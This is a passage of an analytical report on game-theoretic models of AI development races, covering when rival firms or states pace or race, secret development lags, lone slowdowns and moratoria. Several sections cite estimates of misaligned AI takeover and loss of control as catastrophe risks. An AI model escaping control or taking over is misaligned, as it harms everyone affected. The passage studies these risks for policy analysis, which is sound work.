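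The table shows what would happen if each firm had to choose at the start between pacing and racing, and could never switch. Here the hazard above the threshold is constant, and the other numbers are unchanged.

| Hazard | Both pace | Race while the rival paces | Both race | Pace while the rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.526 | 0.417 | 0.294 | Deadlock |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma |
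| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.238 | Stag hunt |

The game changes at hazards of 0.5 and 1, which equal (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh's main result has the same two cutoffs but different outcomes, because the firms in their model can respond to each other.

### Racing, pacing, or either

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm using the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level race while they are below the threshold and move at speed g once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety research catches up, but if they are far above it, they race. When one firm is behind, it races until it draws level, and the leader chooses its best response, which may be to race a little further before slowing down or never to slow down.

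They then ask when each strategy forms a Markov perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the current threshold, and is a best reply from every possible starting position. The answer depends on the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has both firms pacing for ever from the threshold.
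- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Below the lower cutoff, joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, so either firm would abandon a plan to pace. A firm that races forever from the threshold can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does. The rival cannot overtake it, so the hazard is the same as in a joint race, and the firm earns more profit if the rival is slower.

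At these hazards, the firms would race even if they had to choose a single speed for both, so rivalry isn't what keeps them from slowing to the pace of safety research. Either firm could truthfully say that its rival won't slow down, but it would gain nothing from an agreement that both slow down.

The upper cutoff comes from the case where a firm at the threshold is ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. While the leader paces, it avoids all danger but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If the effective hazard is higher than that, the leader gains by pacing for a while, even if it has to race again when the rival draws level.

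If two firms are level and A slows down while B keeps racing, B immediately takes the frontier past the threshold, so A loses ground without avoiding any danger. But B is now the leader, and above the upper cutoff a leader at the threshold would gain by slowing down even if its rival raced. B's threat to race forever is therefore not credible. In the last row of the table, this removes the equilibrium in which both race, leaving only pacing. In the middle row, pacing becomes an equilibrium because each firm can respond to the other. Otherwise the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

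The gap between the two cutoffs is (1 − g)β, which is wide when each firm's progress greatly reduces the other's profits. In fiercely competitive markets, therefore, there is a large range of hazards at which the firms might either pace or race, and the model does not determine which. Both would prefer to pace, except at the lower cutoff, where they are indifferent.

### The same rival in two equilibria

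In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, the leader starts at the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and its rival at 0.10. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, and what happens next depends on the equilibrium.

If the rival follows the racing strategy, it keeps going while the leader slows down. The leader gains a short period of safety but then has to race again from a level position. Slowing down is worth 0.340 to the leader, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start. The objection is correct here, although the leader loses only about 1.5% by slowing down anyway.

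If the rival follows the pacing strategy, both firms pace once they are level and the danger never arises. Slowing down is then worth 0.370 to the leader. The technology, the profits and the hazard are the same in both cases, so whether "others won't slow down" is true depends on which equilibrium the firms are in. At an effective hazard of 1.2, the leader would do better by slowing down against either rival. Even against a rival that never slows down, it would get 0.322 by slowing down and 0.313 by racing.

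Until it draws level, the rival races at full speed in both equilibria, because even the pacing strategy has a follower race. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a follower has a reason to hurry besides its own profits, since a leader is less willing to slow down if it has to wait longer for its rival. A leader that sees its rival racing to catch up therefore learns nothing about whether the rival would pace later.

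The leader does not have to be confident that its rival will pace. If it thinks the rival will either pace once the two are level or race forever, slowing down gains it 0.025 in the first case and loses it 0.005 in the second. It should therefore slow down if the chance of pacing is more than about one in six.

### Large leads and late starts

In this model, a long lead makes the leader less willing to slow down. With the same numbers and a constant hazard, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead at the threshold would rather race for ever, even if its rival would pace once it had caught up. The rival would need about 0.59 units of time to close the gap, and the leader's advantage would shrink throughout. In its policy, by contrast, Anthropic promises to delay only when it has a significant lead or can match careful competitors. Developers with large leads may have more room for caution, but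 in the model they also have more profit to give up.

Firms also cannot return to pacing if they start too late. Suppose two level firms are already above the threshold, with a constant hazard of 0.9. They will pause for safety research only if they are no more than about 0.062 above it. A pause from that distance takes about 0.12 units of time, or under four years if one unit is 30 years, and carries an 11% chance of disaster. If they are further above the threshold, both firms race forever under the pacing strategy. A pause would then expose them to the same hazard for longer with no growth in profits, and safety would come too late to make up for this.

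This resembles the "nothing left to lose" effect in *Racing to Ruin*. Postponing a slowdown can remove the firms' incentive to slow down. How quickly that happens depends on the hazard. If the danger rises steeply as firms get further ahead of safety research, rather than staying constant, a pause quickly makes them safer, even before the research has fully caught up.

### Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience

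Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research, a higher hazard and a lower discount rate all favour pacing. Each change either widens the range of cases in which pacing is an equilibrium or leaves it the same, and none makes racing an equilibrium where it was not one before.

Faster safety research affects the incentive to race in two opposing ways. It makes racing less dangerous, because the frontier pulls away from the threshold more slowly. But it also lets firms that pace develop faster, so they give up less by not racing. The second effect is at least as strong as the first under the model's assumption that the hazard rises no more steeply as the distance between frontier and threshold grows. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same profit parameters, pacing becomes an equilibrium once safety research reaches a tenth of full speed, and racing stops being one above 55%.

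Even very fast safety research may not eliminate the racing equilibrium if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to distance ahead of the threshold. As g approaches one, racing firms move ahead of the threshold so slowly that serious danger arises only far in the future. With α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, racing remains an equilibrium at any g below one if the hazard rises by no more than 4 per unit of distance.

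Patience matters for the same reason, since patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later part of a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard rises by about 6.4 per unit of distance. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to 1.12, which is above the upper cutoff, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. Raising it to 7 instead lowers the effective hazard to about 0.47, and permanent pacing is no longer possible. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the discount rate does not affect which strategies are equilibria.

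The racing firms in this model already move at top speed, so they cannot respond to better safety research by speeding up and taking more risk. The labs in Gan's model of three competitors can. When he makes safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe at the original speed falls from 75% to 63%. But the labs then raise the share of computing power that they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, which brings the chance of catastrophe back up to 66%. In this illustrative scenario, the labs' response cancels about a quarter of the safety improvement. Better safety research is therefore probably good for pacing but not a substitute for it.

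### The threat of renewed racing

Firms in a Markov equilibrium look only at the current position, so they do not punish each other for past conduct. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that remember. Under a grim trigger strategy, both firms pace as long as both have always paced, and if either stops, both race forever.

With a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm that stopped pacing would see its value fall from 0.40 to 0.345, because its rival would start racing immediately. The threat is credible because racing is the rival's best reply once it expects the firm to race. In general, this holds if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. A willingness to race can therefore help keep both firms pacing, if it depends on what the rival does.

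The punishment is extreme because it harms both firms and never ends. In the model, nobody mistakes a pacing firm for a racing one, but a real developer could misread a rival's new AI system and set off a permanent race by accident.

The grim trigger also works for many profit functions other than the exponential one, as long as joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing at every capability level the firms reach. If one future advance were so profitable that both firms would rather race for it, they could not sustain pacing forever, even if pacing were better for both today.

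Allowing firms to remember does not always make restraint possible. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and

r + effective hazard > (α² + β²)/(α − β),

then joint racing for ever is the only subgame-perfect outcome when the firms start level at the threshold. With α = 2 and β = 1, the left-hand side has to exceed 5. The example's discount rate of 3 is too low for this, so the result would not apply there even at a low hazard. The condition is needed because one firm far ahead of a stationary rival can earn more than two level firms put together. Patient firms might therefore find some other arrangement more profitable than racing side by side.

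Two firms can cooperate by taking turns, so that one races while the other waits, and then they swap. This can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the hazard is a constant λ between the two cutoffs and r + λ is less than α. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, and each keeps to the arrangement because the other would otherwise race forever. But taking turns pushes the frontier above the threshold, so cooperation can expose everyone to danger that they would avoid in a Markov equilibrium where both firms pace.

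Fudenberg and Koh also bound the probability of disaster in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that r is greater than α and safety research moves at more than half of full speed. When a firm pauses, its rival is left in front and has its own reasons to avoid a disaster, which also protects the paused firm. Pausing may therefore guarantee a firm more than joint racing would. If it does, each firm can count on that higher payoff later in the game, which raises what it can guarantee itself now. No equilibrium can give a firm less than the final guarantee, so disaster cannot be too likely too soon. If pausing guarantees no more than racing, the bound is weaker.

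### Racing behind closed doors

So far each firm has seen its rival's speed immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm deploys each new model after a fixed lag L. Until then, the model is hidden, earns no profit and creates no danger. A firm can now race in secret for time L before its rival finds out and starts to race too. By then the first firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival cannot close because both are moving at top speed.

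With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the parameters used above, the value of breaking away is

0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4L).

The value of racing in secret is 0.345 with no lag, 0.377 at a lag of 0.25 and 0.395 at a lag of 0.5. It reaches 0.40, the value of pacing, at a lag of about 0.61. At longer lags, a firm would do better to race in secret, so pacing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that broke away at a lag of 0.61 would gain a lead of 0.30, and its profits would be about 36% higher than those of a firm with the same capability but no lead.

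If the hazard is always below (1 − g)α and the effective hazard is above the lower cutoff, pacing can be sustained up to some maximum lag. If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can be sustained at any lag, because racing would not be worth the danger even if the rival never noticed. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible however short the lag. These results use a weaker equilibrium concept than the earlier results, one that does not always require threats to be credible. Under this concept, joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

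If one unit of time is 30 years, a racing firm's profits would grow by less than 7% a year even if its rival stood still, which is very slow for AI. Secrecy seems hardly to matter on that scale, because a lag of 0.61 is about 18 years. In a faster invented example, the discount rate is 10% a year, racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 1 a year, and the rival's racing lowers them at a rate of 0.95. Safety research again moves at half of full speed. Pacing then becomes possible at a hazard of 2.5% a year. The longest lag that still allows pacing is about seven weeks at a hazard of 3% a year, seven and a half months at 5%, and 19 months at 10%. Concealment is therefore most damaging when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

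Shorter lags never make pacing harder to sustain in this model, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* faster news of a stop could sometimes lead firms to keep racing. The results differ because a firm in this model watches for its rival speeding up, so it has no reason to wait for proof that the rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by embedding outside evaluators.

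The assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful. Fudenberg and Koh cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. If hidden models are dangerous, racing in secret is less attractive because it exposes a firm to the danger sooner. But a rival that believes everyone is pacing may also already be in danger.

### Losses that the firms do not count

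In these examples, joint racing is certain to end in disaster, while joint pacing carries no risk. The firms still value racing only 14% less than pacing (0.345 against 0.40), because they discount the future heavily and, as in *Racing to Ruin*, lose only their remaining profits in a disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any wider losses into account, and that racing would be an equilibrium in fewer cases. A small extension of their model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the hazard is constant, and each firm counts a disaster as a further loss of k times what it would be worth if both were pacing. Joint pacing then beats joint racing once the hazard exceeds

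(1 − g)(α − β)/(1 + k).

If a firm gives other people's deaths and losses nine times as much weight as its own value, the lower cutoff in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.05, or from about 1.7% to 0.17% a year on the 30-year scale. The public's losses from extinction would be many times greater than any firm's value, so even a firm that cared about only a small part of them could have good reason to pace at hazards where the original model predicts only racing.

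This omission biases the model towards racing and matters particularly for interpreting the low-hazard region. If two firms both prefer to race at a hazard of 1% a year, racing serves their shareholders' interests, but not necessarily anyone else's. Gan's model has the same limitation. His benchmark is the speed that is best for the labs collectively, which leaves out benefits to customers and losses outside the industry.

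### Two firms and a known pace of safety

Other assumptions make pacing look easier than it probably is. There are only two firms, and both know the hazard and exactly where the safety threshold lies. In Gan's scenario, if extra labs do not change the industry's total hazard at a given speed, two labs devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, three devote 50% and four devote 95%. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. The labs in his model cannot reward each other's restraint, so these results do not rule out pacing by a larger group. But a grim trigger among many firms would break down as soon as any one of them departed from it.

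The speed of safety research is also fixed in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whatever the firms do. In reality it depends on how developers use their resources. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a lab that must divide its chips among safety research, capability research and customers. A lab that slowed its capability research could move some computing power to safety research, which would raise g and make pacing more attractive. But if safety findings protect everyone, each firm might prefer to leave the research to its rival.

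Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. In his scenario, safety research has to reduce the hazard of the most advanced model by a factor of about 57 to meet a limit on monthly risk. At the productivity he assumes, this would take at least 17 months even if the lab put all its computing power into safety research. The scenario allows 30 months for all development, so if the true productivity were less than 57% of what he assumes, the lab could not finish in time, however it divided its computing power.

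Firms that tried to pace would face the same uncertainty about g. One firm might believe it was keeping to the speed of safety research while its rival, with a more pessimistic estimate, thought it was racing ahead. Under a grim trigger, that disagreement alone could start a race between two firms that both wanted to pace.

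## Does one developer's slowdown lower the risk?

A developer that slows down alone can still lower the risk, because its own systems become less dangerous and its rivals may have less reason to hurry. Gan quantifies both effects in a model of three competing labs.

### What a month of delay is worth

The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, a lab devotes 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research, and takeoff lasts 18 months. A lab's computing power doubles every six months, no matter how fast the lab develops AI.

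Each lab creates both state risk and transition risk, and safety research reduces both. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level by 64%. A full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and three quarters of the hazard comes in its last three months.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes regulations for American developers. The group gives both figures "for the sake of example" and says that it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff. It had recently published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, thinks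 that loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of only 5% to 10%, although they do not assume a rapid takeoff.

A lab that slows down reaches each capability level with more safety knowledge, but it is also exposed to the state risk for longer. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. At full speed, the extra knowledge lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.11 and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.03. The value of a month is therefore 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3%. If all three labs took one month longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

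Delay lowers the risk only if the knowledge gained from safety research in the extra time reduces the risk more than the longer exposure to danger increases it. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and slowing down would be pointless whatever rivals did.

The condition is simplest for a complete pause in which computing power stops growing too. Such a pause lowers the risk if

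σ × (hazard still to come) > current state hazard,

where σ is the rate at which safety research reduces the hazard, or 8.6% a month in the baseline. At the start of takeoff the left-hand side is about 12% a month and the right-hand side about 0.2%. A 12-month pause at that point reduces the later cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.49 and adds 0.02 during the pause itself. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%. (Gan chose σ to produce this 40%, another of the AI Futures Project's example figures.) About 16 months into a full-speed takeoff, however, the state hazard has reached 8% a month, and from then on a pause raises the risk.

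The AI Futures Project instead favors slowing down late in takeoff, when it thinks haste is most dangerous and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's baseline, safety research is equally productive throughout, and the danger ends when takeoff does, so a lab that pauses near the end only postpones reaching safety. Both assumptions are doubtful. If better AI makes safety research much faster, a late pause could be the most valuable kind.

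### Why three labs race

Each of the three labs in the model receives its payoff at the end of its own takeoff, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three payoffs. Half of the industry's value is a prize for commercial leadership, and the labs share the other half equally. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level.

Finishing a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 0.25% because of discounting and by 2.5% because the lab is more likely to win the prize. It also raises cumulative hazard, but only by a third of the value of a month, since each lab creates a third of the industry's hazard. The other two labs lose just as much from the added hazard, but the lab ignores their losses (the hazard externality). It therefore keeps speeding up until a third of the value of a month equals its combined gain of 2.75%,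 which is when a month is worth about 8.3%.

A common rule moves all three labs together, so none gains an advantage and every loss counts. The best rule for the labs slows them until a month is worth only 0.25%. The table also shows what happens if only one of the two forces behind the race is present.

| What the labs respond to | Value of a month where they settle | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
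|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting only (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Discounting and the hazard externality | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Discounting and the contest | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| All three (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The common rule is close to a pause at first. But computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so 0.06% of a lab's stock at the end is more than its entire stock at the start. If a common rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most a year, the best such rule leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

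How much of the danger is attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If the labs first count the full loss from their own hazard, which removes the externality, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The two shares average 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. With three labs, the externality triples the effect of everything a lab gains from speed, including its gain from the contest.

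Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25%, based on one forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. From there, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. Removing the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction if it is done first and 20% if it is done second. His claim that the contest causes most of the damage therefore holds only if the danger is very high.

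### When one lab slows down alone

Gan then makes one lab keep to a lower research share and works out how the other two respond. Both rivals start at 50%.

| Slower lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk if one lab slows down | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The strict futility claim is false in this model, because one lab acting alone can lower the risk from 75% to 57% by adopting the common-rule share. But that reduction is only 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound every lab, and a 57% chance of catastrophe is still extremely high.

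Most of the improvement comes from the slower lab's own systems. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, because the slower lab would have removed nearly all of its third of the hazard. The rivals' response delays their arrival by only about two months. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, the hazard depends only on the frontier, so a slower lab would not reduce it while its rivals stayed ahead. If that were true here and the rivals still slowed to 35%, the risk would be about 71%. How much a lone slowdown helps therefore depends on whether each lab's systems are a separate source of danger.

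Slowing down also reduces the lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though it is more likely to survive. Each rival's expected payoff more than doubles.

Rivals do not always slow down in response. When one lab drops back, each rival is more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But the contest between the remaining labs may also become closer, which makes a small lead more valuable. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if

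prize / payoff that each surviving lab gets anyway > N(N − 2),

where N is the number of labs. If the ratio is lower, they speed up. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the only rival always slows. With three it is 3, which is exactly the ratio in Gan's baseline, so the rivals barely react to a small slowdown. With four labs it is 8.

Each lab also races harder when there are more labs, because it has more rivals to win the prize from and ignores a larger share of the losses. One lab's restraint would probably achieve less in a larger industry, since it would remove a smaller share of the total hazard.

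The labs in this model choose one research share for the whole of takeoff. A pledge by all three to follow the common rule would not hold without enforcement, because each would gain by speeding up again. The slower lab keeps its safety research at 5% of computing power and gives the rest of what it saves to customers, and its safety findings do not help its rivals. A lab that put the spare computing power into safety research and shared the results might achieve considerably more than 27% of the common rule's benefit.

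Requiring every lab to do more safety research would help less than a common rule on speed, because the labs would again respond by speeding up. If all three had to devote 25% of their computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 54%, compared with 4% if they also followed a common rule on speed.

### Where the calibration fails

Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose to devote 50% of their computing power to capability research. For some plausible inputs, no strength produces that result.

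One such case is a takeoff shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each month of exposure adds more risk. In a nine-month takeoff, exposure cancels 6.4 percentage points of the monthly benefit from added knowledge, compared with 2.6 points in an 18-month takeoff. A lab whose rivals devote 50% to capability research would then do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as possible. If the contest is as strong as in the baseline, all three labs go as fast as possible, finish in seven months and face a 77% chance of catastrophe.

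The fit also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, a range that includes the medians from the surveys of AI researchers. Discounting and the hazard externality would then be enough to push labs past 50%, even without a contest. The fit fails too if delay is less useful than Gan assumes, either because a 12-month pause leaves the risk above about 49% or because state risk makes up more than about 79% of the danger.

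These failures mean that the 27% figure should not be treated as even a rough forecast, but they do not mean that slowing down is useless. The more general result, that one lab's restraint lowers the risk but by much less than a common rule would, depends less on the exact numbers.

### How bad the other winner has to be

Gan's labs are all equally dangerous, so his results do not test the worse-winner claim. An invented example can. Suppose that a careful developer creates a 20% risk of catastrophe by racing, and that slowing down would cut this to 5% if it stayed ahead. If a careless rival took the lead, the risk would be 30%. Let q be the chance that slowing down hands the rival the lead. The total risk after slowing down is

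(1 − q) × 5% + q × 30%.

This is below 20% as long as q is below 60%. The developer should therefore slow down even if it is slightly more likely than not to lose the lead. More generally, slowing down lowers the risk if q is below

(risk from racing − risk from slowing) / (risk from the rival − risk from slowing).

| Risk if the rival leads | Slowing down lowers the risk if the chance of losing the lead is below |
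|---|---|
| 20% | 100% |
| 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 20% |

If the rival is only as risky as the developer, slowing down lowers the risk unless the rival is certain to take the lead as a result, and even then the risk is no higher. The objection therefore holds only if the rival would win and is also substantially more dangerous than the developer.

The case for slowing down also depends on how much it reduces the risk. If it cut the risk only from 20% to 15%, the 60% threshold would fall to 33%. But a developer that races may still lose its lead. If the rival has a 20% chance of overtaking it, racing carries a 22% risk rather than 20%, and the threshold rises to 68%.

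The calculation assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that the rival will finish its system either way, and that this system carries a separate 30% risk. The total risk is then 44% if the careful developer races and 34% if it slows down, whoever finishes first. In that case, staying ahead helps only if the leader can use its lead to stop the rival or make the rival's system safer.

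Developers may also misjudge each other. Two equally careful companies could each believe the other is less careful and race for that reason. This is how Tan's saviour premium can speed up a race between well-meaning companies. A developer that makes the worse-winner claim therefore needs evidence about its rival that an outsider would accept.

### The case for staying at the frontier

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the company's February 2026 policy change by saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. His argument explains why a company might want to keep up, but not how keeping up would make anyone safer.

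*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarizes a rough plan written to accompany the AI 2040 scenario, contains a better argument. The plan is for a responsible company that is one to 12 months ahead of its rivals. The company keeps advancing until its AI systems are capable enough to take over AI research and safety research, provided it can make them trustworthy. It then pauses and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy. Waiting until then helps because more capable systems can speed up safety research more. A company that stopped much earlier would not have such systems to use or study.

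*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a similar plan for a company with a lead of two to nine months. Gan's baseline gives a rough estimate of how much using such a lead to pause might reduce the risk. If one developer were the only source of danger and paused at the start of takeoff, a four-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to about 63%, and a nine-month pause to about 48%. The developer would stay in first place if its lead was longer than the pause.

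This argument supports building a lead to use for safety, but not racing all the way through takeoff, since a company that never uses its lead gets no safety from it. The plan still accepts substantial risk because rivals are close behind, and the roadmap concedes that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". The roadmap also expects real companies to behave less reasonably than the plan recommends.

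A company that intends to slow down later may also change its mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats Anthropic's new policy as a question of trust because the company abandoned earlier commitments. Competition can in this way reduce the difference between a careful developer and a careless one, and the worse-winner claim depends entirely on that difference. If the developer in the invented example had to drop precautions to keep up, and its risk from racing rose from 20% to 28%, it should slow down unless it was more than 92% likely to lose the lead.

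### What a slower developer can do with the time

The roadmap also considers a company that stops advancing and lets itself be overtaken. The company could then put all its resources into safety research and give the results to whichever company ended up in front. Making such a large sacrifice would also show governments and competitors that it took the danger seriously.

The main objection is that competitors might not use the safety methods they were given, especially if those methods were expensive or slowed them down. The roadmap takes this objection seriously but warns that a company has a selfish reason to believe it. It also says chief executives would be very unlikely to accept the option, even though it could look obviously right in hindsight. The objection is weakest for cheap methods that any developer could adopt without losing speed, so a company planning to fall behind would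 do best to work on those.

A slower company could also use its AI systems to develop ways to verify that others had slowed down, or to demonstrate dangerous capabilities to governments. Either could make a common rule more likely, and in Gan's baseline a common rule reduces the risk almost four times as much as one lab's restraint. But a company that has lost its lead may have less influence over governments and less revenue to pay for this work.

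Improving security may be the most useful thing the developer could do. Followers can catch up by stealing a leader's models and algorithms, or by distilling its models, which means training their own on the outputs. The AI Futures Project argues that when followers depend heavily on these methods, a leader that slows down also slows them, while one that races with poor security may end up giving them its best system. The roadmap goes further, calling an early slowdown "basically free" if the followers' progress comes mostly from leaks. In that case, the chance of losing the lead could be far below the 60% in the invented example, even against a careless rival. The leader's slowdown would not hold back a follower that makes its own discoveries.

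## Does the argument hold between the United States and China?

A company that falls behind in an AI race loses profits, but a state may also lose its security. No court can enforce a deal between two great powers, and each can threaten the other with sabotage or war. But a government can bind every developer on its own territory, so one company's refusal to join need not make a national slowdown fail.

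### The case for racing

The argument for racing rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let one state dominate all others. If advanced AI provides one, an authoritarian state that developed it first could make its rule permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in 2024, and American officials have since adopted much of it. The Trump administration wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

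The strongest form of the argument accepts that AI could escape human control. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of it to work on safety. He also thought the United States could use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime. A country that stopped first would give up both options, and might never get them back if its rival won.

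Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt several steps of this plan. China would have to accept American supremacy without starting a preventive war. The American government would have to use its lead to improve safety, although the current administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. An American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States. These objections weaken the plan but don't address the fear behind it, that losing to an authoritarian state could be nearly as bad as extinction.

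### Whether racing provokes the rival

*Against racing to AGI* (July 2025), by two of the same philosophers, starts with the prisoner's dilemma it attributes to supporters of racing, then changes the payoffs in three steps. The payoff numbers only rank the outcomes in a state's order of preference.

| Payoffs to one state | Neither races | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
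| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first change reflects several separate dangers. Even if researchers learned to make AI do what its developers intend, people could misuse it, a rival could start a preventive war, or competition could push societies into handing more power to AI systems. Racing also makes safety research less useful. Tests for dangerous capabilities help only if the developer can stop when a model fails them. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models.

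The second change reflects doubt about how much the winner would gain. Dominating a rival may require a lead of many generations of AI rather than one. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because a rival that could steal the leading model would not stay far behind. *Against racing to AGI* puts AI companies' security at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can withstand the best-resourced state attackers.

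After these two changes, racing is still at least as good as not racing, whatever the rival does. Only the last change turns the game into a stag hunt, and that change assumes cooperation is possible, which supporters of racing deny. The argument would not need that assumption if a state racing alone also faced some of the extra risk. Its payoff would then fall below 3, and a state would do best to hold back if its rival did.

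The claim that racing provokes the rival matters even in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in the table's second row, a state does better by holding back if this makes its rival more than 33 percentage points less likely to race. With the supporters' own payoffs, the drop has to be more than 50 points, and more than 67 if the rival would otherwise be certain to race. The philosophers see reason to expect some effect, because a state that races makes its rival fear domination and may convince it that mutual restraint is impossible. They don't estimate how large the effect is, and they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

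Their main alternative is cooperation. States could agree on safety tests and penalize violations, or even agree not to build AGI for now. They could also work together on safety techniques and on preventing misuse without limiting how fast anyone develops AI. The philosophers admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing such agreements. Economic sanctions are the obvious starting point, but a state that expected to dominate the world might not care about them.

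### When a moratorium serves each side

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.

One state, the frontrunner, has a capability lead Δ over the other, the laggard. If both race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability

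P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where σ measures how much luck matters. A state that races while its rival pauses gains speed, which has the same effect as adding 0.15 to its capability. But if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI. The winner of a safe race gets 1, the loser gets 1 − W, and a loss of control costs both sides C. W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner.

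In a solved example, Δ = 0.1, σ = 0.1, W = 1 and C = 3. The frontrunner wins 73% of the time if both sides make the same choice, 92% if it races alone and 38% if the laggard races alone.

| | Frontrunner's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Only the frontrunner races | 0.37 | −0.34 |
| Only the laggard races | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.17 | −0.22 |

This is a stag hunt, but the laggard needs much more trust than the frontrunner. The frontrunner should pause if it thinks the laggard is at least 17% likely to pause. The laggard needs to think the frontrunner is at least 86% likely to pause, because it gains almost nothing from pausing if the frontrunner also pauses and loses a good deal if the frontrunner races.

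In general, the laggard prefers to pause alongside a pausing frontrunner if

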